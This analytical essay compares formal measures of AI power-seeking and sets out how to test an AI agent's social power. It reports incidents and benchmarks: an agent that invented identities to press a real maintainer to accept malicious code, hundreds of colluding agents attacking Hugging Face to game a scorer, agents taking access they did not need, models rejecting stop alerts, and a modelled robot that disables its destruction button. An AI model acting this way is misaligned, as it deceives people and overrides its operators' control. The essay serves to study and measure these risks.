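The best-known measure comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, who call it POWER, in capitals. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a *transition function* gives the probability of each next state. A *reward function* *R* gives each state a value and represents a possible goal. A discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The POWER of a state *s* is

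POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*, *R*) is the largest discounted total reward the agent could expect from *s* if *R* were its goal, and E averages over a chosen distribution of goals. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. In our example the agent enters a room and stays there, so POWER is the expected value of the best room it can enter.

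One action *seeks more POWER* than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high. If the clerk always helps, an agent that walks to A rather than B seeks more POWER, even if it went there only because A was closer. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out, seeking power in this sense is compatible with any number of goals, including a selfless desire to benefit humanity. The definition may still be useful for predicting what agents will do, but it doesn't imply that they want power for its own sake or want it over anyone. (Tests of deployed systems may define the term differently, as *SysAdmin* (2026) does by counting actions that don't serve the goal a human specified.)

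POWER doesn't separate power from luck. An agent locked in one room controls nothing, yet its POWER is 1/2, the average value of a room. An agent that chose rooms at random would also get 1/2 on average, so we could subtract this amount, much as Barry subtracts luck from success. That leaves 1/4 for A with a willing clerk, 1/6 for B and zero for the locked-in agent. But if our distribution of goals gave one room a value close to 1, an agent locked in that room would have POWER close to 1. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) rejects POWER partly for this reason, arguing that a measure should track the ability to change outcomes rather than the value of the reachable outcomes.

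Turner and colleagues recognise that POWER depends on the distribution of goals, and that some distributions give the highest POWER to a state in which the agent has been shut down. Their main results therefore concern *most* distributions. If one state's options contain a copy of another's, with the states renamed, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions. With a willing clerk, A's three rooms contain a copy of B's two, so A has at least as much POWER as B for most distributions.

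This makes the result depend less on the room values, but no less on the clerk. If the clerk always refuses, A has one room, B's options contain a copy of it, and the same theorem favours B. If he helps only some of the time, neither set of options contains a copy of the other, so the argument doesn't rank them. The mathematics is sound in all these cases, and the conclusion changes only because we changed the clerk's behaviour in the transition function.

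If the transition function includes the right value of *q*, POWER correctly gives A the value 1/2 + *q*/4. But an agent whose clerk always obliges (*q* = 1) then gets 3/4, the same as an agent with three keys of its own, so POWER doesn't distinguish an agent that depends on the clerk's goodwill from one that doesn't.

A more serious problem is that the transition function stays the same whatever the agent's goal, so a clerk who opens rooms for a delivery is modeled as opening them for a burglary too. A real clerk may refuse. If people would help an AI agent with harmless tasks but resist harmful ones, averaging over goals this way overstates the agent's capacity to do harm. The overstatement is smaller if the agent can hide its purpose, but then the model should include what the clerk knows.

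### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed *empowerment* in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can determine its later situation, without referring to goals:

empowerment = max *I*(*a*; *s*′).

The mutual information *I*(*a*; *s*′) is the number of bits one could learn about the agent's action *a* by observing the resulting state *s*′. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could mix its actions. If each of *n* actions leads to a different state, empowerment is log₂ *n*. State A therefore has about 1.58 bits if the clerk is willing and 0 if the clerk is unwilling, and state B has 1 bit.

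Empowerment handles this kind of luck better than POWER does, because an agent locked in a room has no empowerment, however pleasant the room is. But it also counts effects that nobody would want. Someone who can independently switch ten lights on and off in an empty basement has 10 bits of empowerment, far more than someone with keys to two rooms.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, says that POWER "seems better" than empowerment as a measure of an agent's power. But POWER doesn't automatically avoid the problem of the lights. If we treat the lights' 1,024 patterns as separate states and draw an independent value for each, the agent's POWER is 1024/1025. Whichever measure we use, we first have to decide which differences between states matter, much as we have to choose the weights for an index of power.

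Empowerment penalises an unreliable clerk more heavily than POWER does. If he grants each request with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the agent with the front room, A has more empowerment than B only if *q* is above about 0.77. The threshold is higher than 2/3 because his refusals make the agent's actions harder to infer. An agent in the front room may have chosen it or been refused another. Like POWER, empowerment treats the clerk's behaviour as part of the environment, so a clerk who grants every request gives the agent as much empowerment as a set of keys would.

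### Influence on what another agent does

Natasha Jaques and colleagues, in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), look directly at how other agents respond. They give an agent *k* an extra reward during training for affecting what the others do:

influence of *k* = Σ *D*[ *P*(*aⱼ* | *aₖ*) ‖ *P*(*aⱼ*) ].

The sum is over every other agent *j*. *P*(*aⱼ* | *aₖ*) gives the probabilities of *j*'s actions given the action *k* took, and *P*(*aⱼ*) gives the average of those probabilities over every action *k* might have taken in the same situation. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical.

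Suppose that on half of all days the agent asks the clerk to open a room, and he opens it on those days only. After a request, the probability that he opens it is 1 rather than the average of 1/2, so the influence is 1 bit. If he opens the room every morning anyway, the influence is zero. The measure also correctly assigns zero influence to Dahl's man on the street corner, who commands drivers to do what they were already going to do.

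But a contrary clerk, who opens the room only when nobody asks, also produces 1 bit of influence. Dahl's subtraction distinguishes the two, giving 1 for the obliging clerk and −1 for the contrary one. The influence reward shows only that the agent changed what the clerk did, not that the clerk did what the agent wanted.

The result also depends on how often the agent asks. If it asks on 99 days out of 100, the obliging clerk opens the room on 99% of days, and a request has an influence of only about 0.015 bits. He is as responsive as before, but what he does after a request now differs little from what he does on average.

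These points show that the reward measures influence on one occasion rather than power, because it takes the other agents' current policies and the current situation as given. They aren't objections to its intended use, which is to help agents learn to coordinate. *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, an informal, unreviewed post, instead proposes measuring a player's impact on some numerical outcome. An investigator could choose an outcome that matters to the agent, such as how many rooms it can enter.

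### POWER with other players

In a 2021 post written under Turner's mentorship, Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER to games with several players. Each player has a possible goal and a strategy, and *σ* lists everyone's strategies. A player's POWER is

POWER(*i*, *σ*) = E[ max over *i*'s actions of *i*'s expected reward, given the others' strategies in *σ* ],

where E averages over the goals that player *i* might have.

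The post illustrates this with a team project. If your teammates do whatever you ask, you have as much POWER as their behaviour can give you, and if they sabotage whatever you want, you have as little as possible. One case between these extremes is a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone does what is best for themselves given what the others do. If the clerk's strategy is to help with probability *q*, the agent's POWER in A is 1/2 + *q*/4. This is the same figure as before, but anyone who reports it must now specify the clerk's strategy.

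Stavrianos also proves a result about *constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The sum of the players' POWER is at least that total, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they don't. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. If both players always show heads, each could win by responding correctly to the other, so each has POWER 1 and the sum is 2. If both choose at random with equal probabilities, neither can expect more than 1/2, so each has POWER 1/2 and the sum is 1. The sum is lower when both play well because neither has the other's mistakes to exploit.

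In a comment on the post, Turner says he first thought of power as the ability to enforce your will even against the best efforts of the other players, but decided that this "wasn't quite right". Using the strategies people actually follow avoids the pessimistic assumption that everyone else will oppose you. A commenter objects that we then have to find out what those strategies are. This is difficult because a stranger's strategy includes how he would respond to requests that nobody has made yet.

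The measure also doesn't cover an agent that gets its way by making others change their strategies. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Turner points out that a driver who tears off his steering wheel, and convinces the other driver that he has done it, can force her to swerve. Turner considers this kind of power out of scope, which is reasonable for a post about competition over resources, but it leaves out some of the most effective ways of controlling people.

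The measure can also count luck as power when the players' goals are correlated. The old godfather's men act on their guesses about his wishes, which we could represent by letting their goals vary with his. He then has a lot of POWER without doing anything, as a believer in elicitory power would want. But someone without a vote whose wishes just happen to match the voters' also gets a high score. The model represents the match between their goals, but not whether one person's wishes are the reason for the other's.

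Turner later added a caveat to his copy of Stavrianos's post, saying it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an AI system's goals. The caveat is a serious problem for predictions that a system will seek power because of the reward it received in training. It matters less for measuring capacity, since we can treat the reward functions as a list of things an agent might want.

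### A measure of human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes giving AI systems the objective of increasing human power, which requires a measure of what people can do. Its measure, *informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous power* (ICCEA power), counts roughly how many goals a person could achieve, allowing for her mistakes and for what she believes about others.

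A goal is a set of states that the person might want to reach. For every goal, the robot predicts how she would act if she had it. The prediction combines habit with a tendency to choose better options more often, though not always. It also uses her expectations about other people, which may reflect social norms and may be wrong. The robot then calculates *V*(*g*), the probability that she would reach goal *g* given what she, the other people and the robot are really likely to do. Her power is

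*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^*ζ*,

where the sum is over all her possible goals and *ζ* is usually 2. If she can choose between *k* goals and be certain of achieving whichever she chooses, her power is log₂ *k* bits.

Suppose a visitor has the clerk's help in state A, and her possible goals are to enter each of the three rooms. She can always reach the front room, and she reaches each of the other two with probability *q* if she wants to. The sum of the squared probabilities is therefore 1 + 2*q*², compared with 2 for the keys in state B, so A gives her more power only if *q* is above about 0.71. Heitzig and Potham square the probabilities so that unreliable options count for less, because they want robots to make people's options more reliable.

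The visitor's beliefs about the clerk can matter as much as his behaviour. Suppose he always helps, but she expects him to refuse and habitually goes to the front room without asking. She will reach the front room whatever she wants, so Heitzig and Potham's measure gives her zero power. POWER would give her 3/4, because it assumes that she will choose the best available action. Heitzig and Potham's answer seems better if we want to know what she can get as things are. It also avoids giving power to the prisoner who could get out if he knew what to say to his guard.

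A robot can therefore increase people's power by telling them what it will do. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that can perform one of two tasks for a person. If it assigns one task to each of two buttons and labels them, she can get whichever task she wants, so her power is 1 bit. If it performs a task without asking, her power is 0 bits. If it doesn't tell her what each button will do, she can only guess, so she reaches either goal with probability 1/2. The sum of the squared probabilities is then 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2, and her power is log₂(1/2) = −1 bit.

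Unlabelled buttons get a negative score, worse than no buttons, because of the penalty for uncertainty. The example allows only one press, so she can't use what she learns from it. If she could press again, the model would have to include what she had learned.

More options can also reduce power. In their model of a person who makes mistakes, the probability that she picks the right one of *k* options is *e*^*β*/(*e*^*β* + *k* − 1), where a higher *β* means fewer mistakes. With *β* = 2 and *ζ* = 2, she has about 0.89 bits of power with three options, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty. Empowerment would keep rising with the number of options because it doesn't account for her mistakes.

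This measure excludes some luck, but not all of it. If every possible outcome satisfies exactly one goal, someone who will get the same outcome whatever she does has zero power, however good that outcome is. But if goals overlap, one outcome can satisfy several. A prisoner who can't change anything would still have log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power if his cell satisfied eight of his possible goals, such as being indoors and being dry. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem if they follow their suggestion that each course of events should fulfil exactly one goal.

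The measures are less successful at separating people's own power from what they can do only because the robot helps them. The model assumes that people act cautiously, as if the robot might do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out, but the final probabilities depend on what the robot will actually do. If a robot reliably fetches any one of a thousand things on request, its owner has nearly 10 bits of power. This is a good estimate of what she can get today, but she would lose most of that power if the robot stopped helping.

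Heitzig and Potham find that the robot would generally let people pause it but disable a button that would destroy it, because they would then permanently lose its help. Because the robot counts its own help as part of people's power, it has a reason to limit their power over it.

They suggest reducing such dependence by making the robot assume that it may, at some small rate, turn into an agent that acts randomly or tries to minimise human power. Suppose a robot takes the clerk's place and assumes a 5% chance in each period of turning against the visitor and refusing her requests from then on. After one period, A still gives her more power than B, about 1.49 bits against 1. B gives her more from the seventh period, when the probability that the robot is still helpful falls below 0.71. So the adjustment can discourage long-term dependence, but only if the robot gives enough weight to later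 periods.

Calculating all this takes a lot of computation. In a small environment with no loops, the robot can work backwards from the final states, considering every person, goal and combination of actions. With ten people who each have five options, a single state has 9,765,625 combinations of human actions. If the environment has loops, the equations may have several solutions. In one example with a single person and two states, she chooses the better action with probability 0.52, 0.59 or 0.72, depending on the solution, because what she expects of her later choices affects her choice now.

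Heitzig and Potham got the method to work in a small grid world with one robot, one person and a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the person's way without knowing where she wanted to go. So their objective can produce helpful behaviour in a simple case, but a person who needs a door opened is much easier to model than an office full of people who may refuse.

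### Work from 2026

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar measure from axioms. For example, increasing a person's ability to achieve any of her goals must increase her power, and adding a goal she can't reach must leave it unchanged. The formula for individual power has the same logarithmic form, but it uses a discounted probability of reaching each goal, so goals that take longer to reach count for less. The new version also takes a model of human behaviour as given instead of calculating it from people's beliefs and habits, which simplifies the formulas but requires someone to supply the model.

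They say they haven't investigated people's ability to influence what *other* people can achieve or how much power others have. The measure can still capture some social power, because a manager's goals may include getting Ahmed to leave the firm. But making him leave counts as one achievable goal, just like repainting her office. Someone who wants to know how much power she has over other people would have to calculate that separately.

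The paper also mentions that one could measure the collective power of groups. This could capture what the prison guards could do together, but there would be many groups to measure, since twenty people can form more than a million. The measure would also need to account for what members know about one another. Otherwise, it would include power that the jogger's neighbours don't know how to use.

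Compliance is more prominent in Oberman's model, where an AI adviser can only send messages to a person. She follows its advice with probability *ε* and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. The adviser's power is the largest difference its messages could make to what she does and what happens, compared with having no adviser. If the advice differs from what she would have done, the adviser's power over a single step is *ε*. An adviser whose messages have no effect has no power, even if things turn out well for it.

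The model also lets the adviser change *ε*:

*ε* next time = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*).

Here *η* is how strongly a message encourages reliance, and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. We can apply this to the clerk by replacing *q* with *ε*. Suppose he starts by helping half the time, his willingness doesn't fade, and each day's flattery closes 5% of the remaining gap between *ε* and 1. After eight days *ε* is about 0.668, just enough to make A better than B. Measuring his compliance only on the first day would miss the agent's capacity to increase it.

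Whether an adviser would choose to encourage reliance may depend on how long it has. In Oberman's worked example, an adviser that wants approval does best by encouraging reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, also treat gaining other people's help as central, arguing that social power depends partly on attracting the attention of people who can help one get what one wants.

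Oberman instead measures the human's power as what the human can guarantee whatever the adviser says. If we similarly treated the clerk as her opponent, state A would guarantee her only the front room, and B would be better on average, at 2/3 against 1/2. But someone who values the front room more than either room in B would still be better off in A. Oberman keeps a separate guaranteed value for each possible set of preferences instead of averaging them. This avoids having to choose a distribution of goals, but some situations then can't be ranked.

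The model leaves out people who use advice without following it. Oberman gives the example of a driver who hears a recommendation to turn, infers that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. An adviser could exploit such inferences, so counting only obedience may understate the adviser's power.

### Taking people out of the scenery

The first three measures in this table prefer A if the clerk always helps, but the last treats him as an opponent and so prefers B whatever he does:

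| Measure | A, clerk always helps | A, clerk never helps | B | A is better if the clerk helps with probability above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.71 |
| Empowerment | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.77 |
| Average value guaranteed against the clerk | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Never |

The first three measures give different rankings only if he helps between 67% and 77% of the time. Outside that range, the ranking depends more on what we assume about him than on which of the three we choose. The general fault is to treat other people's compliance as part of the agent's environment, which makes it look as permanent as the number of doors.

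One fix is to report power as a function of each person's strategy. For the clerk, this means reporting 1/2 + *q*/4 instead of 3/4. This is easy with one clerk, but the number of combinations grows quickly with more people, and we need evidence about how each of them would respond to different requests. We could save computing time by simulating a random sample of combinations, but a thousand simulations would have about a 90% chance of missing a pattern of refusals that occurs once in ten thousand.

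The model also has to include how people respond to one another, which is usually harder to learn than how often each of them helps. In the prison where every guard leaves if Frost does, a 1% chance that Frost resigns gives at least a 1% chance that the governor loses everyone. If we saved time by assuming that each of the five guards independently had a 1% chance of leaving, we would put the probability of losing them all at one in ten billion.

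We can avoid estimating probabilities by calculating the worst case, but this requires solving a game against the other people. It also doesn't count help that is very likely to continue. We could consider only the responses that people might sensibly make, as we did for Ahmed and his manager, but we would then have to justify that limit.

A quicker check is to recalculate the measure after removing a helper. Without the clerk's cooperation, A falls from 3/4 to 1/2, while the agent with three keys keeps its 3/4. But removing one person at a time can miss dependence on a group. If two clerks can each open all the rooms, removing either makes no difference, although the agent loses two of its three rooms if both refuse. With twenty helpers, checking every pair takes 190 further calculations, and would still miss this dependence if a third clerk could also open all the rooms.

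## Testing an AI agent for social power

The formal measures must assume how people will respond to an agent, but an experiment can measure their responses. Suppose a wholesaler has an AI agent that chases late orders by messaging the warehouse supervisors, who decide whether to release goods before the customer's payment clears. The agent can read customer records and sends its messages under the sales director's name. An accounts clerk will tell any supervisor who asks that the payment is on its way. The firm wants to know how much power the agent has over the supervisors.

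The tester should first write out the full claim: "Under the present rules, during June, the agent can get a supervisor to release goods before payment clears, by sending messages in the sales director's name, with the clerk's help, even if the supervisor would rather wait. This affects the firm, which loses the money if the customer never pays." Without a written claim, the tester can decide afterwards what counts as success. If a supervisor kept the goods but promised to look into the matter, the tester could count that as success.

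The tester next picks some orders at random, keeps the agent silent about them, and records how often supervisors release the goods anyway. This keeps the agent from getting credit for releases that would have happened without it. Sending a standard form about some other orders also helps. If the form works as well as the agent, the agent still has an effect, but so would anyone who could send the form.

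For the remaining orders, a coin toss should decide whether the agent tries to get the goods released or held back. Suppose supervisors release 40% of orders when they hear nothing and 70% when the agent writes to them, whichever outcome it asks for, because any message reminds them that the order exists. The agent then has a large effect on the supervisors but no control over what they do, and a tester who gave it only one goal would miss this. The coin toss also prevents the agent from choosing orders that supervisors were about to release anyway. For a few orders, the tester could tell supervisors what the agent wants while the agent stays silent. If they comply, the outcome passes Abizadeh's welcome test even though the agent did nothing.

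The supervisors should also differ in how willing they are to release goods early. We would learn little about the agent's power from willing supervisors alone, as with the three reviewers who already approved most requests. The tester has to classify the supervisors before the agent contacts anyone, perhaps from their past decisions, because a tester who knows the results may be tempted to call everyone who gave way "willing". Language models can play the supervisors in thousands of trials, but a simulated supervisor may give way more or less easily than a real one. Some trials are therefore worth repeating with staff who have agreed to receive test requests at unannounced times.

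Then the tester removes the agent's supports one at a time: the clerk's help, the access to customer records and the director's name. This shows whose power the test has been measuring. The tester should also remove all three together, because one support may make up for the loss of another.

Each of these comparisons needs many trials. Suppose the agent approaches 30 reluctant supervisors, independently of one another, and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.095. The 95% upper confidence limit on the agent's success rate is therefore about 9.5%. An agent with a 9.5% success rate would have about a 63% chance of persuading at least one of ten supervisors. To bring the limit down to 1%, the tester would need about 300 failures in a row. Asking one supervisor 30 times doesn't count as 30 independent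 trials, although it is a good test of whether the agent can wear her down.

Finally, the tester reports a profile instead of a single score. With invented figures for the share of orders released, it might look like this:

| Supervisors | No message | Agent wants release | Agent wants delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Undecided | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Reluctant | 5% | 35% | 5% |

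Suppose also that reluctant supervisors release 33% of orders if the agent loses access to customer records, 30% if the clerk stops helping, and only 8% if the director's name disappears from the messages. Most of the agent's power over reluctant supervisors then comes from the director's authority, and the firm could remove most of that power by changing the name on the messages.

### Trying, succeeding and seeking more

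Suppose an agent's task is to get one pallet released, and it asks a supervisor to exempt all its future orders from payment checks. The request in the log shows that the agent tried to get more power than it needed, even if the supervisor refuses. The agent could also gain that power without trying, if another supervisor offered the exemption unprompted.

Neither episode shows that the agent *tends* to seek more power. To find out, the tester would have to give it many different tasks, including some where an exemption would not help, and see how often it asks for one. The tester should therefore report separately what the agent attempted, what difference it made, and how its attempts vary from task to task. Otherwise readers can mistake a failed attempt for proof that the agent has power, or a success that the operator ordered for a tendency to seek more of it.

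### Persuading strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI systems can influence people, from four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The conversations typically took 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

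The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans. They moved people 4.6 points further than a group of elite debaters, who had chosen the stances they expected to argue best, researched them for about eight hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

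The researchers fixed the stances in advance, assigned people to persuaders at random and had a proper baseline. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. So the AI's advantage over experts seems to depend on how much it can write. A platform might remove that advantage by limiting the length and speed of messages, but the AI would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

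Each issue in the experiments had only one stance, so we can't tell how far the same system could have moved people toward the opposite one. The people who disagreed with a stance were also willing listeners, because they had volunteered and were paid. In real life, a hostile target can close the window after the first message. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive AI may be unable to reach the people it is meant to persuade. In our template, the recruitment service and the researchers who paid the participants therefore count as helpers.

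Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting her to do something. The fourth experiment is more useful here, because it gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This is good evidence of influence over a real action that cost people at most £1, but it doesn't show whether the AI could get anyone to set up a monthly payment.

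The effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Nobody tested whether the AI could persuade these people again, so the results don't show that it had lost its power over them. It might have been able to renew the effect, as a teacher can repeat an instruction that pupils forgot overnight. But the follow-up does rule out the claim that one conversation secures someone's support for the following year.

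### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who was not part of the test, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

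The agent tried to influence a real person and failed, but one failure is weak evidence of how often such an attempt would work. By the calculation we used for the 30 supervisors, the true success rate could still be as high as 95%. The maintainer may have been unusually careful, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A proper test would need a closed copy of the project and consenting maintainers who differ in how careful and how busy they are.

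AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left behind material and instructions that later agents found and used. So we can't conclude from these runs that Mythos 5 behaves this way about a fifth of the time.

The incident also doesn't establish that the model tends to seek power. AISI explains the agent's behavior as a persistent attempt to complete its task. In some runs, faulty prompts had led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, though it also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the safety filters, and it isn't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. This uncertainty matters more for judging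 the agent's inclinations than its capacities, because a message written for a maintainer the agent believes is fictional could still persuade a real one.

### Agents that joined one another

Earlier that month, AI agents had influenced each other on a much larger scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

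Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. This figure gives only the first of Dahl's two probabilities, the chance that an agent joins the attack when others are sending messages about it. But hundreds of isolated agents would hardly have had the same idea on the same day, so the messages probably made a large difference. METR also thinks the agents together reached some milestones that similar agents probably would not have reached alone. It is reasonable to say they had power *with* one another.

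It is much less clear that any of them had power *over* the others. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. They were generally inclined to help other agents, and about 95% of those in the attack were copies of a single model. An agent that invited them to join was in a position like Evans's when her colleagues agree with her nine times in ten. Because the agents were so alike, 700 of them joining isn't like 700 people deciding independently to join.

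One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, after other agents pressed them to. This is better evidence of influence, because the request conflicted with what they would otherwise have been trying to do. But the agents making these requests often chose agents that had little of their budget left, and so had less to lose.

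The agents may also have mistaken requests from other agents for instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If that explains their compliance, the coordinator's authority came from their training, much as the wholesaler's agent gets its authority from the sales director. A tester could check this by labelling the same requests as suggestions from an agent with no authority, or by having the coordinator ask the others to stop.

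Something like the removal of a helper happened by accident. The runs of all the attack's main coordinators had ended by the morning of 12 July, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. But many other agents' runs ended at about the same time, and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to losing the coordinators.

METR could reconstruct a lot of influence from the records, but it couldn't vary the circumstances. It had no access to the main model, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of what the agents would have done under different conditions. It also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and expects that they made errors it didn't catch. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)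 that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked. They sought access they weren't supposed to have, but mainly to pass a test, which isn't evidence that they wanted lasting control over anyone.

### How often agents seek power

We hear about incidents because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often agents seek power. *SysAdmin* gives a rate for one kind of work. Seven models each looked after a Linux computer, completing ten tasks in a row. Each model did this ten times in each of four conditions, with or without a threat of termination and with or without a warning that someone would look for shortcuts, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Power-seeking included acquiring access that a task didn't need.

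An AI judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. Corrected for the judge's errors, the models' rates ranged from 0 to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and it often started on tasks that nobody had given it yet. The researchers think some of this was due to confusion rather than strategy.

A low rate means little if the judge can't recognise power-seeking, so the researchers also told one model to seek power openly. The judge flagged all 40 of those runs, so it can detect blatant cases, but an agent that seeks power without being told to may be less obvious. The reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks the judge had passed and assumed it was right about the rest.

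The number of tasks also makes the results look more precise than they are. Grok 4 Fast scored zero on 400 tasks, but these came from 40 conversations, each with the same ten tasks in the same order. If the tasks were independent, its true rate of power-seeking would probably be below 0.75%. If we count conversations instead, power-seeking could still occur in about 7% of them. Grok 4 Fast also tended to give up on a hard task after four or five turns. Across all the models, power-seeking appeared in 1.0% of tasks that took five turns or fewer and in 8.7% of those that took between 16 and 20, so we can't assume that a model that behaves well on short jobs would also behave well on one that lasts a week.

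*SysAdmin* always leaves the agent a legitimate way to finish its task. *SafeMCP* (2026) describes a benchmark with 80 invented tools in which obstacles, such as a refused permission, force the agent to either fail or gain power it shouldn't have. An agent that never takes more power than it needs might still break a rule to avoid failing, so it could do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

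This difference may reconcile the low rates in *SysAdmin* with the incidents of July 2026. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, an estimated 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted route, and some of AISI's agents wrongly believed that they had no permitted solution. But the models in the two incidents were also mostly newer than those in *SysAdmin*, which is another possible explanation. Giving the same model both solvable and impossible tasks would help separate the two explanations.

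The agents in *SysAdmin* acted on a computer. A model that gives itself extra permissions there might be very bad at persuading a colleague to grant them, and a very persuasive model might never ask for extra permissions.

### Whose power it is

If the wholesaler's agent can get goods released, it may be unclear whether the supervisors are under the agent's power or the firm's. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a rough test in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), by which A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, can do otherwise, and isn't under another agent's effective control. A system that merely applies rules somebody else wrote may be only a tool of that person's power.

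How substantial an effect is depends on its size and robustness, so the profile of the wholesaler's agent would help us apply the first condition. Lazar adds that small effects can matter if they reach enough people. Suppose 10,000 voters are evenly divided between two candidates. If a system got 1% of one candidate's supporters to vote for the other, that other candidate would win by 100 votes, even though the system had hardly any power over any one voter.

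The ability to do otherwise is harder to test. Giving the agent opposite goals shows that the outcome depends on its goal. But when the operator assigns the goals, this is equally good evidence that the *operator* can get either outcome by using the agent. To distinguish the agent's power from the operator's, we need cases in which the agent departs from what its operator wants. The deception by AISI's agent is one such case, since nobody had told it to deceive the maintainer.

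In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, the researchers told the AI which stance to argue, matched it with listeners and set its general strategy, so by Lazar's third condition they had most of the power. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that outside the laboratory, power could go to whoever can deploy the best systems, such as a rich campaign, or to the developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. We could test which has more control by looking at what the model does when a campaign's instructions conflict with the developer's rules.

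Lazar's three conditions are meant to be sufficient for power, but an agent that fails one may still have some. A bailiff acts on a court's orders, but he still has some power over a tenant who begs him for another hour to pack. Similarly, the wholesaler may decide which orders its agent chases, while the agent decides which supervisor to pester and what to tell her. The wholesaler then has power over which goods go out, and the agent has some power over how the supervisors spend their afternoon.

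Effective control of an agent is also a kind of power, so we can test it in the same way. We would test whether the operator can get the agent to stop, by a specified method, even when stopping means failing its task. AISI shut down its runs within an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun about three days earlier. AISI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing, which is a weaker power than being able to stop them whenever they misbehave.

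*SysAdmin* includes a small test of control by instruction. Partway through some tasks, the models received a security alert, with the correct code, that told them to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Both models' responses expressed doubt that the message was genuine, which would be a sensible reason to refuse if an impostor had sent it. The benchmark scored these refusals separately, so its power-seeking rates exclude them, although its definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination.

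An operator whose messages the agent ignores can still switch off the machine, so it controls whether the agent runs but has little control over what the agent does until then. The wholesaler could test its own control by telling the agent to drop an order just as a supervisor is about to give in. It should try this through each channel it expects to use in an emergency, including on a day when the sales director is away.
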